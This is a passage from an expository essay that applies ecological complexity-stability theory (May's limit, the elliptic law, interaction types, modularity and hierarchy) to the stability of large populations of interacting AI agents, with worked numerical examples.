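As σ rose further, more species died out one at a time. Each extinction removed some links, and the leading eigenvalue stayed at or just below zero. The community passed the limit for its original 100 species without collapsing. It became unstable only when the survivors reached the limit for their own number, in line with Baron's result. Differences in abundance among the survivors don't change that limit much. *The effect of population abundances on the stability of large random ecosystems* (Gibbs, Grilli and colleagues, 2017) showed that these differences affect how fast a large random community recovers, but not whether it recovers.

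Even then, the community need not disappear. It may cycle, fluctuate chaotically or lose many species at once. Altieri's *Glassy features and complex dynamics in ecological systems* (2022) reviews models of what happens next. If the two species in every pair affect each other equally, the community can settle into any one of very many stable states. If the effects are unequal, it can become chaotic. A small, steady flow of immigrants keeps the chaos going indefinitely, but without it the changes become slower and slower.

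Hu and colleagues topped up every species daily, which supplied such a flow and may partly explain why their communities kept fluctuating. An operator who automatically restarts every agent that fails might have the same effect on an agent population. The restarts would preserve every agent, but they would also keep the population from shrinking until it was small enough to settle.

Rainforests and coral reefs, which people often cite against May, can have huge numbers of species and persist even if he was right that most random communities of that size would be unstable. Their communities aren't random, because the species in them today are the ones that were able to live together. Pettersson and colleagues found that the survivors in their simulations weren't random either, since extinction had removed the species that fitted in worst.

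The same caution applies to agents. If a company has run 200 agents together for a year, it has probably removed or rewritten those that caused trouble. We can therefore infer little from its success about how 200 newly assembled agents would behave.

### When more species make a community more stable

Some models give the opposite result to May's without any special arrangement of links. Mazzarisi and Smerlak (2024), in *Complexity-stability relationships in competitive disordered dynamical systems*, studied competing species and varied how growth and competition depend on population density. In one version, each species follows the rule

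rate of change of *x* = *x* − *m* · *x*√*x* · *T*

where *x* is its abundance, *T* is the total abundance of the other species and *m* is the strength of competition. Suppose that all *S* species are equally abundant and one of them rises by 1%. Its growth rises by 1% but its losses rise by 1.5%, so the deviation shrinks at a rate of 0.5. This self-regulation is the same however many species there are. Each of the other species accounts for an equal share of the losses, so each link has a strength of 1/(*S* − 1), which falls as species join.

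The pattern most likely to grow is one in which one species gains what another loses. Its eigenvalue is

λ = −0.5 + 1/(*S* − 1)

With two species this is 0.5, so the equilibrium is unstable. With three it is zero, and with eleven it is −0.4, so adding species here makes an unstable community stable.

The Lotka-Volterra model behaves differently because its self-regulation also weakens as species join. Newcomers make every species scarcer, and in this model both self-regulation and the links shrink in proportion to abundance. The ratio of σ to *d* stays the same while *S* grows, so σ√(*SC*) eventually exceeds *d*. In Mazzarisi and Smerlak's version, scarcity weakens the links but not self-regulation. Adding species is therefore destabilising if self-regulation grows faster with density than competition does, and stabilising if competition grows faster.

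The result still held when Mazzarisi and Smerlak made the strengths of competition random, as long as the rule did not differ too much between species. But they also identified a broad class of models in which adding species always reduces stability. In these models, the growth rate per individual depends on a weighted sum of all the population densities.

In *Diversity begets stability* (2024), Ian Hatton and colleagues argue that real populations follow a rule that makes diversity stabilising. They observe that a population's growth rises less than proportionally with its biomass, which they call sublinear growth. If growth is proportional to biomass to the power of 3/4, for example, a population that falls to a ten-thousandth of its former size grows ten times as fast per unit of biomass. Competitors can make a species that grows this way rare but can't eliminate it, and communities with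 more species are more stable.

In this model, growth per unit of biomass has no upper limit as a population shrinks. Aguadé-Gorgorió, Lajaaiti and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking sublinear growth*, point out that this unrealistically prevents any species from dying out. When they replaced unlimited growth with more realistic assumptions, adding species led to extinctions again. The version of Mazzarisi and Smerlak's model above avoids unlimited growth, but it also protects rare species, because losses per individual fall to zero as a species becomes rare. A similar objection may therefore apply.

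Changing environments might produce the same kind of regulation without this assumption. *Spatiotemporal noise stabilizes unbounded diversity in strongly-competitive communities* (2026) adds space and random environmental changes to the Lotka-Volterra model. Only the two together let any number of strong competitors coexist stably.

To apply these models to AI agents, we would need to know how self-regulation and the links between agents change as more agents join. For example, each agent might have a fixed amount of attention. If it gives less attention to each message as the population grows but still checks its own work as carefully, adding agents could be stabilising. If handling messages leaves too little attention for those checks, May's result is the better guide.

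### Steady totals and unsteady species

Much of the field evidence that diversity is stabilising concerns a community's total output. In grassland experiments in Minnesota, David Tilman and colleagues sowed plots with different numbers of plant species and measured the plants over many years. Total biomass varied less in plots with more species, but the individual species did not become steadier. In *Bacterial Diversity Stabilizes Community Productivity*, Eisenhauer, Scheu and Jousset (2012) changed the food supply of communities with one to eight strains of a soil bacterium, or introduced invaders, and similarly found that total output varied less in communities with more strains.

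One reason is that the ups and downs of different species partly cancel out when added together. Competition can strengthen this effect, because when one species has a bad year, its competitors take up the space.

The earlier model of two agents shows that a total can be steady while its parts vary widely. Suppose the two agents now compete for the same customers, *x* and *y* are the deviations in their sales, and *a* = *b* = −0.9. The eigenvalues are −0.1 and −1.9, so the pair is stable but close to the limit. A deviation in total sales fades quickly, while a shift of customers from one agent to the other fades very slowly. Under steady random noise, the variance of total sales is about half what it would be without interaction, but the variance of each agent's own sales is more than five times as large. Total sales become even steadier as competition strengthens towards the limit, so an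 operator who monitored only the total would get no warning that the pair was close to instability.

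## Does it matter whether agents help, compete with or exploit one another?

The two sellers in the last example took customers from each other. May's random links leave out relationships of this kind, because one member's effect on another is unrelated to the effect in return. In nature the two effects are usually related. Foxes benefit from rabbits and harm them, bees and flowers help each other, and neighbouring plants compete for light. Allesina and Tang worked out how these pairings change May's limit in their 2012 *Nature* study of random matrices, described earlier. With the same number of links of the same strength, a community of predators and prey can be several times as large as a random one and still be stable, while one whose members help each other has to be much smaller.

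### From a disc to an ellipse

In the formula for two agents, λ = −1 ± √(*ab*), effects of the same sign move one eigenvalue towards instability, while effects of opposite signs only make the pair oscillate. With only two agents, mutual help and mutual harm of the same strength have the same effect on stability. For example, strengths of 0.5 and 0.5 give the same eigenvalues as −0.5 and −0.5.

In a large system, the average of *ab* over all linked pairs has the same role. If helpful and harmful effects balance overall, dividing this average by σ² gives the pair correlation, *r*. The value of *r* is 1 if the two effects in every pair are equal, −1 if they are equal and opposite, and 0 for May's random links.

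A fact about matrices connects *r* to stability. If we leave out self-regulation, the squares of the eigenvalues add up to the sum of the products *ab*, with each pair counted twice. The average squared eigenvalue is therefore about σ²*SCr*. For an eigenvalue *x* + *iy*, the real part of the square is *x*² − *y*². When *r* is positive, the eigenvalues must spread further in the real direction than in the imaginary one, and when *r* is negative it is the other way round. May's disc becomes an ellipse that extends σ√(*SC*)(1 + *r*) to either side of its centre and σ√(*SC*)(1 − *r*) above and below it. Mathematicians call this the elliptic law. Only the width matters for stability in continuous time, so the condition becomes

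σ√(*SC*)(1 + *r*) < *d*

At *r* = −1 the ellipse shrinks to a vertical line, and the system is stable however many members it has. The opposed pricing agents are an example, since their effects on each other cancelled exactly in Thorne's calculation. The effects in natural pairs rarely cancel so closely, because one member can affect the other strongly and be affected only weakly in return.

The condition assumes that the average effect is zero. Allesina and Tang (2015), in *The stability–complexity relationship at age 40*, give a more general version for when it isn't. Suppose the existing links have an average strength μ, and every member deviates upwards by the same amount. Each member then receives about (*S* − 1)*C* pushes averaging μ. Since all members receive roughly the same total, the pattern keeps its shape, and its eigenvalue is about

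−*d* + (*S* − 1)*C*μ

If μ is positive and large enough, this eigenvalue lies to the right of the ellipse and determines whether the system is stable. It grows in proportion to *S*, whereas the ellipse grows only with the square root of *S*.

In a large population, a slight lean towards help is enough to push the separate eigenvalue past the edge of May's disc. This happens once μ exceeds roughly σ/√(*SC*). With σ = 0.3, the threshold is about 0.1 when each member has ten partners and 0.03 when each has a hundred.

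### Four kinds of community

Allesina and Tang drew each effect from a normal distribution, kept only its size, and then assigned its sign according to the type of relationship. The average size is 0.80σ, so the product of two independent sizes averages 0.64σ². *r* is therefore −0.64 for exploitation, where one side gains and the other loses, and 0.64 for a mixture in which half the pairs compete and half help each other.

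The table applies their formulas to the earlier example, with *C* = 0.1, σ = 0.3 and *d* = 1. The figures for pure competition come from the general formula of 2015. Each figure is the leading eigenvalue before subtracting self-regulation, so the system is stable if the figure is below 1. In the rows for competition and mutualism, σ refers to the interaction strengths before they were all given the same sign.

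| Type of link | 100 members | 400 members | 1,000 members | Largest stable size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | 0.34 | 0.69 | 1.09 | about 840 |
| Random | 0.95 | 1.90 | 3.00 | about 111 |
| Competition | 1.50 | 2.98 | 4.70 | about 43 |
| Competition and mutualism mixed | 1.55 | 3.11 | 4.91 | about 41 |
| Mutualism | 2.37 | 9.55 | 23.9 | about 42 |

Exploitation is stabilising because it counteracts deviations from equilibrium. Extra rabbits feed more foxes, which then eat the extra rabbits. Stronger links between the two species mostly make their numbers rise and fall faster.

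In the mixture of helping and competing pairs, both types of pair reinforce a deviation. A member that rises lifts its helpers, which lift it further, and pushes down its competitors, which then push down on it less. Random links contain both types in equal numbers, but they also contain pairs that counteract a deviation, so the reinforcing and counteracting effects largely cancel out.

Pure competition has the same two-member loops, but when all members rise together, each holds back all its competitors, so the rise fades very quickly. The pattern that grows is one in which some members gain at the expense of others. This pattern was also the slowest to fade between the two sellers.

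Mutualism has the opposite weakness, because members that rise together push one another higher. Each member has about ten partners that help it with an average strength of 0.24, so when all of them rise, their combined effect on it is 2.37. This exceeds the self-regulation of 1, and the common rise doubles about every half unit of time. In this theory, mutualism destabilises a community, and more so the larger the community is.

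The last column doesn't show this difference, because the three least stable types reach their limits at nearly the same size. Mutualism differs in how much less stable it becomes beyond that size. For example, suppose every agent affects every other with strength 0.6 and has self-regulation 1. Two helpers are stable, with a leading eigenvalue of −0.4, and so are two competitors. Adding a third helper raises the eigenvalue to 0.2, which makes the group unstable. With three competitors it is still −0.4, and it would be the same with thirty. Competition becomes less stable with size only when the strengths vary. Allesina and Tang suspected that loops of three or more members explained the difference. A deviation that passes around a loop of three helpers returns in the same direction, but three competitors reverse it.

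Their simulations match the ranking. With *C* = 0.25, σ = 0.2 and *d* = 1, at least half the communities were stable up to 482 species for exploitation, 72 for random links, 33 for competition, 28 for the mixture and 23 for mutualism. Arranging the exploitative links as in a realistic food web lowered the limit for exploitation to 202, although many ecologists had expected such structure to be stabilising. Mougi (2016), in *The roles of amensalistic and commensalistic interactions in large ecological network stability*, added links that affect only one of the two species, as when a tree shades a plant. These were more stabilising than competition or mutualism but less so than exploitation, as we would expect, since their *ab* is zero.

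Ecologists often credit weak links with keeping communities stable, but here they make exploitation less stable and the mixture more stable, whereas they made no difference to random links. If most links are weak and a few are strong, a strong effect is usually paired with a weak one in return, which brings *r* closer to zero for the same σ. In the example with 100 members, the leading term for exploitation is 0.24 if the effect sizes are spread evenly between zero and a maximum, and 0.56 for one of the more uneven distributions that Allesina and Tang tested. For the mixture, the same change lowers the term from 1.66 to 1.34.

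### Exploitation in rounds

The advantage of exploitation depends on how quickly agents observe each other. If they move in rounds and respond fully each time, the height of the ellipse matters as much as its width. For the 100 exploiters, the height gives a spectral radius of 1.55, the same as for the mixture, so the swings grow from round to round.

If each agent moves only halfway at each step, the spectral radius falls to about 0.93 and the exploiters are stable again. Half steps don't stabilize the 100 mutualists, whose spectral radius is still about 1.7. The mutualists all drift in the same direction, and smaller steps slow that drift but cannot reverse it. An operator whose agents oscillate might therefore try making them react less sharply to each new message, but this would not stop agents from drifting together.

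Weakening each link in proportion to 1/*S* as members join doesn't stabilize mutualists either. Their effects on one another all act in the same direction, as in the simulated financial fleet, so the total stays near 2.4. Mutualists become stable only if the total help each one receives is less than its self-regulation.

### Benefits that level off

All of this assumes that more help always brings proportionally more benefit. A flower that bees already visit all day gains little from another bee. We can see what this does by taking two species in the Lotka-Volterra model, each of which would settle at an abundance of 1 alone. If each adds 1.5 times its own abundance to the other's growth rate, both grow without limit. Suppose instead that the benefit from a partner with abundance *y* is

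1.5*y* / (1 + 0.75*y*)

which can never exceed 2. The species now settle at about 2.26. At that point, one more unit of the partner would add only 0.21 to a species' growth rate per individual, while one more unit of its own kind would subtract 1. The links have become weak enough for the equilibrium to be stable.

*The role of nestedness and saturating feedback in bipartite ecological systems* (Patil and Altieri, 2026) models this kind of levelling off in large communities with two groups, such as plants and pollinators, with competition inside each group and mutualism between them. A species with total input *x* receives a benefit of *x*/(1 + *hx*), so benefits level off sooner when *h* is larger (the two species above have *h* = 0.5). If *h* is zero, the community has a single equilibrium only while the combined variance of its competitive and mutualistic effects is below 2. The threshold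 is 2 rather than 1 because about half the species have died out by then, and their links no longer have any effect.

One of their examples has a combined variance of 3.07, well above the threshold, and mutualism accounts for 92% of it. By their formula for weak saturation, an *h* of about 0.1 is enough to return this community to a single equilibrium. More species also survived as saturation increased. So once benefits level off, the mutualistic part of the variance destabilizes the community less than the competitive part does.

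Saturation stops a rise from going on forever, but it doesn't cancel mutualism's positive feedback, so the system may settle far from where it began. The two species above ended at more than twice the abundance they would have had alone. If what rises is the price of a product, or confidence in a false claim, an operator may find a stable high level no better than one that keeps rising slowly.

### Nested networks of plants and pollinators

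Real networks of plants and pollinators tend to be nested, meaning that the partners of specialists are a subset of the partners of generalists. A bee that visits only one kind of flower usually visits one that many other insects also use. Several ecologists considered this structure one reason such communities persist. Allesina and Tang cite Thébault and Fontaine's *Stability of Ecological Communities and the Architecture of Mutualistic and Trophic Networks* as support for this view. Thébault and Fontaine combined models with a large collection of real networks and found that architecture and stability differed fundamentally between pollination and herbivory.

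But in Allesina and Tang's own simulations, nesting made mutualism less stable. In one case, nested communities were stable up to 20 species and unstructured ones up to 23. In another, the limits were 16 and 18. Nesting gives generalists the largest total benefit from their partners, so a shared rise in populations grows fastest around them. However, these simulations used proportional benefits and kept the average link strength the same for every species. In nature, a generalist probably interacts less with each partner than a specialist does.

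Patil and Altieri's model removes the first of these limitations, and nestedness has no benefit of its own there either. In their simulated networks, nestedness rose when species had more partners on average, and more species survived. It also rose when partners were divided less equally among species, but then fewer survived. A survey could therefore find more or fewer surviving species in nested communities, depending on whether the average number of partners or the inequality varied more.

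They also ran their model on real networks from a public database and compared each one with randomised versions that kept every species' number of partners. Among the networks that were more nested than expected from those numbers, 56% had lower survival than their randomised versions. That is too close to half to show that nesting is harmful, but we would expect a lower figure if nesting were strongly beneficial. The test measured species survival only in a model, so real nested communities might still benefit in ways the model leaves out.

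### Mixing the types

In 2012 Akihiko Mougi and Michio Kondoh responded to May with a model that combined exploitation and mutualism. They found that communities with both types of interaction were more stable than those with only one, and that adding species or links to the mixed communities increased their stability.

Suweis, Grilli and Maritan (2013), in *Effects of Mixing Interaction Types on Ecological Community Stability*, objected that the mixing was not responsible. Mougi and Kondoh had assumed that a species divides a fixed amount of effort among its partners, so each link weakens as the number of partners rises. They had also fixed each species' effort for mutualism and for exploitation separately, so total mutualistic effort was the same whether 1% or 99% of a community's links were mutualistic.

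Suweis and colleagues changed these assumptions one at a time. When a species had a single budget for all its partners, mixing no longer increased stability. When they dropped the budgets, adding species or links reduced stability for every mixture, and so did replacing exploitation with mutualism. When they applied the budgets to communities with only one type of link, stability again increased with size. These results seem to settle that, in this model, size was stabilising because links weakened as members joined, as in the third case of the table of growing random systems, and that the effect didn't require a mixture.

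Their second objection, that real species don't divide a fixed effort among their partners, is less conclusive. In 21 pollination networks, Suweis and colleagues found that species with more partners interacted more strongly. But their measure adds up a species' interactions with all its partners. A total that rises with the number of partners is evidence against a fixed effort, but each link could still be getting weaker.

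In later models, the answer also depends on how interactions vary with population density and whether species can switch partners. *Density-dependent interspecific interactions and the complexity–stability relationship* notes that the earlier work relied on special conditions such as constant effort, and lets interaction strength vary with density in different ways. When harmful effects depend more strongly on density than beneficial ones, adding complexity destabilises mutualistic communities and stabilises the others. In *Stability of an adaptive hybrid community* (2016), Mougi let species switch to better partners. Switching destabilised communities with a single type of link but made mixed communities more stable, and larger mixed communities could then be more stable than smaller ones. A population of agents that choose whom to consult might resemble this model more than May's, where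 the links never change.

### Cooperation in the gut

The human gut contains hundreds of kinds of bacteria, and the mix stays fairly steady for long periods. Coyte, Schluter and Foster (2015), in *The ecology of the microbiome*, used ecological theory to argue that cooperation is more likely to destabilise such communities than to stabilise them, contrary to what many biologists had assumed. Cooperating microbes can be efficient, which benefits their host, but positive feedback often makes their networks unstable. The host may therefore be better off with some competition among its microbes, even if it makes them less efficient.

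The host can also stabilise the community from outside. Coyte and colleagues analysed three ways it can do this. An immune response to whichever microbes grow too common adds to self-regulation, keeping microbes apart in space weakens the links between them, and feeding them makes them less dependent on one another. An operator of AI agents has similar options, such as capping the agents' activity, limiting which agents can message each other, and giving agents their own sources of information.

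Surveys of microbes fit the prediction that stable communities contain little cooperation. *Transitioning from Microbiome Composition to Microbial Community Interactions* reviews studies in which at least 86% of interactions between strains or species are competitive. *Metabolic ecology of microbiomes* describes cooperation in the human microbiome as relatively rare, but warns that network models of this type are less useful for predicting how a particular community will behave. The rarity of cooperation is also weak evidence for the theory. Microbes that need the same food would compete whether or not competition made their community more stable, and researchers can only test pairs of species that grow in the laboratory.

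### What the agent counterparts might be

The following examples are illustrations, not measurements. The signs come from what the agents are trying to do, and the numbers are invented.

An attacking agent and a defending agent resemble predator and prey. More attacks make the defender more vigilant, and more vigilance makes attacks less worthwhile. In a large population of such pairs, activity should fluctuate but return to its usual level, unless both sides react too sharply to outdated information. If we measure skill instead of activity, however, each side's improvement forces the other to improve, so both effects are positive and the pair can escalate.

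How we classify rival sellers also depends on which quantity we measure. They compete for sales, since one seller's extra customer is often another's loss. But their prices can reinforce each other, as they did for the first pair of pricing agents. When one seller raises its price, the other can charge more, and when one cuts its price, the other has to cut too. This makes the prices mutualistic in the mathematical sense, and a price war and a joint upward drift are both forms of the same instability. We therefore can't tell which row of the table two agents belong in from whether they are rivals in the ordinary sense.

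Agents that endorse one another's claims are the clearest counterpart to mutualism. Suppose several agents are writing a report together, and each becomes more confident in a claim when the others do. Each link between agents has strength 0.15, and each agent's self-regulation has strength 1, perhaps because it keeps going back to the original evidence. Seven agents are stable, because the other six influence each agent with a total strength of only 0.9. An eighth agent raises that total to 1.05, so a small shift in confidence grows. Since confidence cannot rise beyond certainty, a small increase would end with the whole group convinced of the claim, and a small doubt could leave it equally convinced that the claim is false.

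A ninth agent that also endorses the others would make the group more unstable by raising the total to 1.2. But suppose the ninth is a critic that looks harder for errors as the group's average confidence rises, with strength 0.3, and lowers every member's confidence with the same strength. The critic and the group then affect each other with opposite signs, like predator and prey, and the leading eigenvalue falls from 0.05 to about −0.04. The group of nine is barely stable, and a shift in confidence takes more than twenty times as long to fade as it would for an agent working alone.

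## Does dividing a population into modules make it more stable?

An operator worried about instability could divide the agents into teams that interact mostly within the team. May made a similar suggestion about ecosystems in 1972. He used Gardner and Ashby's simulations to compare two communities of twelve species. A community with 15% of the possible links, placed at random, had essentially no chance of being stable, but one with roughly the same number of links confined to three separate blocks of four species was stable 35% of the time.

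The 35% is the chance that all three blocks are stable, so each block's chance must have been about 70%. Ten such blocks would all be stable only about 3% of the time. Dividing the community into blocks also gives no advantage under May's formula. *SC* is 1.8 in both arrangements, so σ√(*SC*) is 0.77 in both, well above the average self-regulation of 0.55. Some blocks are stable anyway because small random systems vary a lot. Below the limit, the same variation makes a community divided into blocks less likely to be stable, because a large undivided community is almost certainly stable there, while a single unstable block among many makes the whole unstable. *Modularity and stability in ecological communities* (Grilli, Rogers and Allesina, 2016) reports that later simulations by Stuart Pimm and others showed the opposite of what May had suggested.

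Modularity is the division of a network into groups with many links within them and few between them. People hope it will bring two benefits. One is a higher stability limit, which means the population can get larger before small disturbances start to grow. The other is containment, which means a failure damages only one group. A population can have either benefit without the other.

### Regrouping links and cutting them

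The 100 agents used earlier have about ten partners each, links that average zero, σ = 0.3 and *d* = 1. Regrouping the links so that the agents form ten closed groups of ten leaves each agent with at most nine partners, about one fewer than before, so the radius falls from 0.95 to 0.90. The table compares this with other ways of dividing the population.

| Arrangement of the 100 agents | Partners per agent | Radius | Agents a failure can reach |
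|---|---|---|---|
| Links placed at random | about 10 | 0.95 | nearly all |
| Regrouped into ten groups of 10 | 9 | 0.90 | 10 |
| Regrouped into groups of 75 and 25 | about 12 and 4 | 1.04 | 75 or 25 |
| Half the links cut at random | about 5 | 0.67 | nearly all |
| All links cut between two halves | about 5 | 0.67 | 50 |

Regrouping the population into tens barely changes the radius but greatly changes how far a failure can spread. By May's limit, groups of 75 and 25 are less stable than an undivided population. The table uses the same connectance inside both groups, so members of the larger group have more partners than before, and that group becomes unstable.

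Cutting links lowers the radius whether or not the cuts divide the population into modules. Removing half the links at random lowers it as much as removing half along a boundary between modules, but only the cuts along a boundary keep failures from spreading between modules.

The radius is also only a rough guide for groups as small as ten. If each group had a 90% chance of being stable, all ten would be stable only about 35% of the time. But an unstable group would not disturb the other 90 agents.

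The same distinction applies to agents that endorse one another's claims. Fourteen agents that each support all the others with strength 0.15 are unstable, since each receives 1.95 in total. Splitting them into two separate groups of seven removes 98 of the 182 one-way links and makes them stable, because each agent then receives only 0.9. If the agents strengthened the links inside their own groups until each received 1.95 again, they would be as unstable as before.

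### When modules change the limit

Grilli and colleagues worked out what happens when the links don't average zero. They measured modularity with a standard score:

*Q* = (links inside modules − links expected there by chance) / all links

A random network scores about 0, and the ten closed groups above score 0.91. A negative score means that members interact mostly with members of other groups. The team divided simulated communities of 1,000 species into two modules and calculated how much self-regulation each community needed. They compared each result with that of a community whose links had the same strengths but were arranged randomly.

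With two modules of equal size, modularity had no effect when the average link was zero or positive. It was moderately stabilising when the average was negative, as in a community dominated by competition. For example, a community might have 1,000 species, 20% of possible links, an average effect of −1 and σ = 1. According to the paper's formulas, splitting it into two unconnected halves with the same total number of links reduces the self-regulation needed for stability by about 9% if the two effects in each pair vary independently, and by about 16% if they have a correlation of −0.75.

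The improvement comes from making the links more predictable. In a random network with a negative average, some of the variation comes from which pairs happen to be linked. Once the community has modules, we can better predict whether two species interact from the groups they belong to, so less of the variation is random. This explains why the benefit is small and why it vanishes when the average is zero.

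Modules of unequal size weakened this benefit and sometimes reversed it. When the average interaction was positive, they always made the community less stable. The benefit also nearly disappeared when the links followed a realistic food-web structure, in which larger species eat smaller ones.

Placing links only between groups, the reverse of modularity, can be much more harmful. If the same 1,000 species form two halves and compete only with species in the other half, the community needs about seven times as much self-regulation as one with random links. When every species in one half becomes slightly more common, the other half declines, which relieves the pressure on the first half and lets it rise further. Two teams of agents could have the same problem if their members compete only with the other team. Links between groups can be stabilising only when the effects of interactions average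 near zero and are strongly opposed within each pair, as between predators and prey. In the simulations, this happened when the groups differed in size.

Grilli and colleagues also tested three real networks. The pattern of contacts in a high school was more stable than a shuffled version when the average link was negative, and less stable when it was positive. The Little Rock Lake food web and a pollination network gave similarly mixed results, depending on the strengths of the links. To tell whether an arrangement of agents is stabilising, an operator therefore needs to know the signs and approximate sizes of the agents' effects on each other, as well as which agents talk to which.

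### How modules contain a disturbance

Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) is the classic account of what he called nearly decomposable systems, whose parts interact strongly within groups and weakly between them. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated walls between rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, those in the same room will be nearly equal within hours, but the rooms will take days to even out.

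For example, suppose there are two rooms with two cubicles each. Heat passes between cubicles in the same room at a rate of 1 per hour for each degree of difference, and between each cubicle and its neighbour through the wall at a rate of 0.01. A temperature difference between cubicles in the same room falls to 37% of its size in about half an hour, whereas a difference between the rooms takes 50 hours. Each room therefore behaves almost as if it were alone in the short run, and responds only to the other room's average temperature in the long run. One temperature per room is then enough to describe how the rooms affect each other.

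If agent teams work this way, an operator could monitor one summary figure per team and would have time to act before an error reached the next team. But weak links only delay the spread of heat in Simon's building, and the whole building eventually reaches the same temperature. A disturbance gets smaller as it spreads only if the receiving group regulates itself.

Suppose one team settles on a mistaken view at a distance of 1 from its usual position and stays there. It affects a second team with strength 0.05. Each member of the second team has self-regulation 1 and receives total support of 0.8 from its teammates, so the second team moves by 0.05/(1 − 0.8) = 0.25. A third team with the same internal support, linked to the second with the same strength, would move by only about 0.06. If the support inside the second team were 0.95 instead, that team would move by 0.05/(1 − 0.95) = 1, as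 far as the first team. Weak links between teams therefore offer little protection to a team whose internal support is already close to its self-regulation.

Simon gave a different argument for modules in a story about two watchmakers, whose watches each have 1,000 parts. One builds each watch in a single sequence, and an unfinished watch falls apart if he is interrupted. The other builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, so an interruption destroys only the subassembly he is working on. If the chance of an interruption is 1% per part, the first watchmaker finishes about 44 watches per million attempts, while the second completes nine out of ten subassemblies. Simon estimated that the first would need about 4,000 times as long per watch. His argument concerns how much work a failure destroys, not whether deviations grow, but it applies to agents on long projects. A team that finishes and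 checks its work in separate pieces loses less when one agent fails.

Simon thought people form modules partly because a person can hold only one conversation at a time. Software agents can often hold many at once, so they may not divide into modules unless someone arranges it.

The official teams may also differ from the groups that contain disturbances, for instance if agents in separate teams edit the same file. Kolchinsky, Gates and Rocha (2015), in *Modularity and the Spread of Perturbations in Complex Dynamical Systems*, proposed finding modules from the system's behaviour, by choosing the division that keeps a disturbance longest in the group where it began. An operator could apply this method with the test described earlier for filling in a community matrix, if the test also recorded how soon each agent changed.

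### Evidence from food webs and springtails

Stouffer and Bascompte (2011) found that more compartmentalised model food webs kept more of their species, because the compartments slowed the spread of extinctions. The benefit was larger in more complex webs. This doesn't contradict Grilli and colleagues, who studied recovery from small disturbances. Modules can have little effect on the leading eigenvalue and still prevent the loss of one species from causing further extinctions.

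However, the benefit depends on the type of interaction. *Complex systems in Ecology* (2022) recounts that in Thébault and Fontaine's simulations, more species survived in more modular feeding networks, but fewer survived in more modular networks of mutualists. Species that depend on help from others probably lose more from having few partners outside their own group.

Real food webs have compartments, and *Origin of compartmentalization in food webs* found that the way species divide up their niches is enough to account for them. Species in the same place that eat similar food will form a cluster whether or not it makes the web more stable, so compartments alone don't show that natural selection or extinction favours them. Likewise, a company's agents might form clusters because its departments do different work.

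The most direct test used springtails, tiny soil arthropods, living in networks of connected patches. *Networks on the workbench* (Gilarranz, Rayfield and colleagues, 2014) describes an early version, in which hundreds of animals moved freely between patches. The researchers sharply reduced the population of one patch and used image recognition to count the animals in the others. Patches in the same module as the disturbed one lost more animals than patches the same number of steps away in other modules, so the boundary between modules gave protection beyond that of distance alone. The full study, *Effects of network modularity on the spread of perturbation impact* (Gilarranz and colleagues, 2017), likewise found that highly modular networks kept the disturbance within the module where it began.

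This is good evidence for containment, but it doesn't test May's limit. There was only one species, and the links were routes that animals could take, not effects of one species on another. When a patch loses animals, others move in from neighbouring patches, so the loss spreads through ordinary migration even in a stable network. *Modularity Buffers the Spread of Spatial Perturbations in Macroalgal Networks* extends the work to the sea. The researchers cleared patches of seaweed so that an invasive turf could spread along thinned corridors, and sampled the patches every summer from 2019 to 2023.

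### What modules cost

The connections that spread disturbances also provide benefits, which dividing a population into modules can reduce. In the 2014 springtail experiment, more modular networks didn't have fewer animals. But in a model from the 2017 study, they supported smaller total populations when there were no disturbances. With even a small local disturbance, the protection from modularity outweighed this loss. Agents can face a similar tradeoff. For example, coding agents that stop sharing files can't overwrite one another's work, but they also can't reuse it. Whether modules are worthwhile for agents should therefore depend on how often something goes wrong.

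Having few links can itself be dangerous. *Persistence Increases with Diversity and Connectance in Trophic Metacommunities* models food webs spread over many patches of habitat, where species repeatedly die out locally and recolonise. A predator with one kind of prey can live only in patches that the prey has reached, and a predator of that predator can live in even fewer. Species with several kinds of prey have more places to live, so webs with more species and links persisted better. An agent with a single source of information has the same weakness as a predator with one kind of prey.

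In *Spatial compartmentation and food web stability*, Mougi (2018) found that dividing a food web into spatial compartments contributed less to stability than ecologists had thought, and strongly destabilised larger systems. A less divided web could be much more stable, particularly with moderate migration between its parts.

A small calculation shows how exchange between groups can be stabilising. Take the eight agents from the earlier example that endorse one another's claims, whose shared confidence grows at a rate of 0.05. A separate group of five such agents has an eigenvalue of −0.4, because each receives less support. Now let every agent also move its confidence towards the other group's average, at a rate *m* for each unit of difference. If *u* is the deviation of the eight and *v* that of the five, then

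rate of change of *u* = 0.05*u* + *m*(*v* − *u*)

rate of change of *v* = −0.4*v* + *m*(*u* − *v*)

Both eigenvalues are negative once *m* exceeds about 0.06, so a modest exchange stabilises the whole population. Complete separation would protect the group of five but leave the group of eight unstable. The exchange works because each group pulls the other back towards its own position, and the smaller group returns to normal quickly. Connecting the group of eight to another group of eight wouldn't help, since both could drift together. Links that only let the groups endorse each other's claims wouldn't help either, because they would add support without any pull back towards the usual level.

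## Does arranging agents in a hierarchy make them more stable?

Dividing agents into modules leaves loops inside each group, and a deviation can still grow as it travels around them. An operator could try to remove the loops by arranging the agents in a hierarchy, where influence runs mainly from upper to lower members. In the strictest version, lower agents have no effect on those above them. Such a system is stable at any size, but a small mistake at the top can become a large one at the bottom.

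### Why a strict hierarchy escapes May's limit

If we number the agents from the top down and each agent affects only those with higher numbers, every entry above the diagonal of the community matrix is zero. This makes the matrix triangular, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, which here all equal −*d*.

The first agent settles, then the second, and so on, however strong the links, as in Gardner's systems without loops. If the agents' deviations stay in the same proportions over time, the highest agent that deviates is not affected by the others, so its deviation shrinks at the rate *d*, and the other deviations must shrink at the same rate.

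The largest system in the earlier table of growing populations had 1,000 agents and a radius of 3.0, above the limit of 1. Cutting half its links at random lowers the radius to 2.1, so the system is still unstable. It becomes stable if the half that is cut is the links that run upward, because every eigenvalue is then −1.

But the eigenvalues don't measure how much the system magnifies a disturbance. Suppose twelve agents form a chain, and each passes on 1.2 times what it receives from the agent above. If each agent has self-regulation 1, a steady push of 1 on the top agent moves it by 1, the next by 1.2 and the twelfth by about 7.4. In a chain of 24 agents, the last would move by about 66. If each agent passed on only 0.8 of what it received, the twelfth would move by less than 0.09, even though all these chains have the same eigenvalues.

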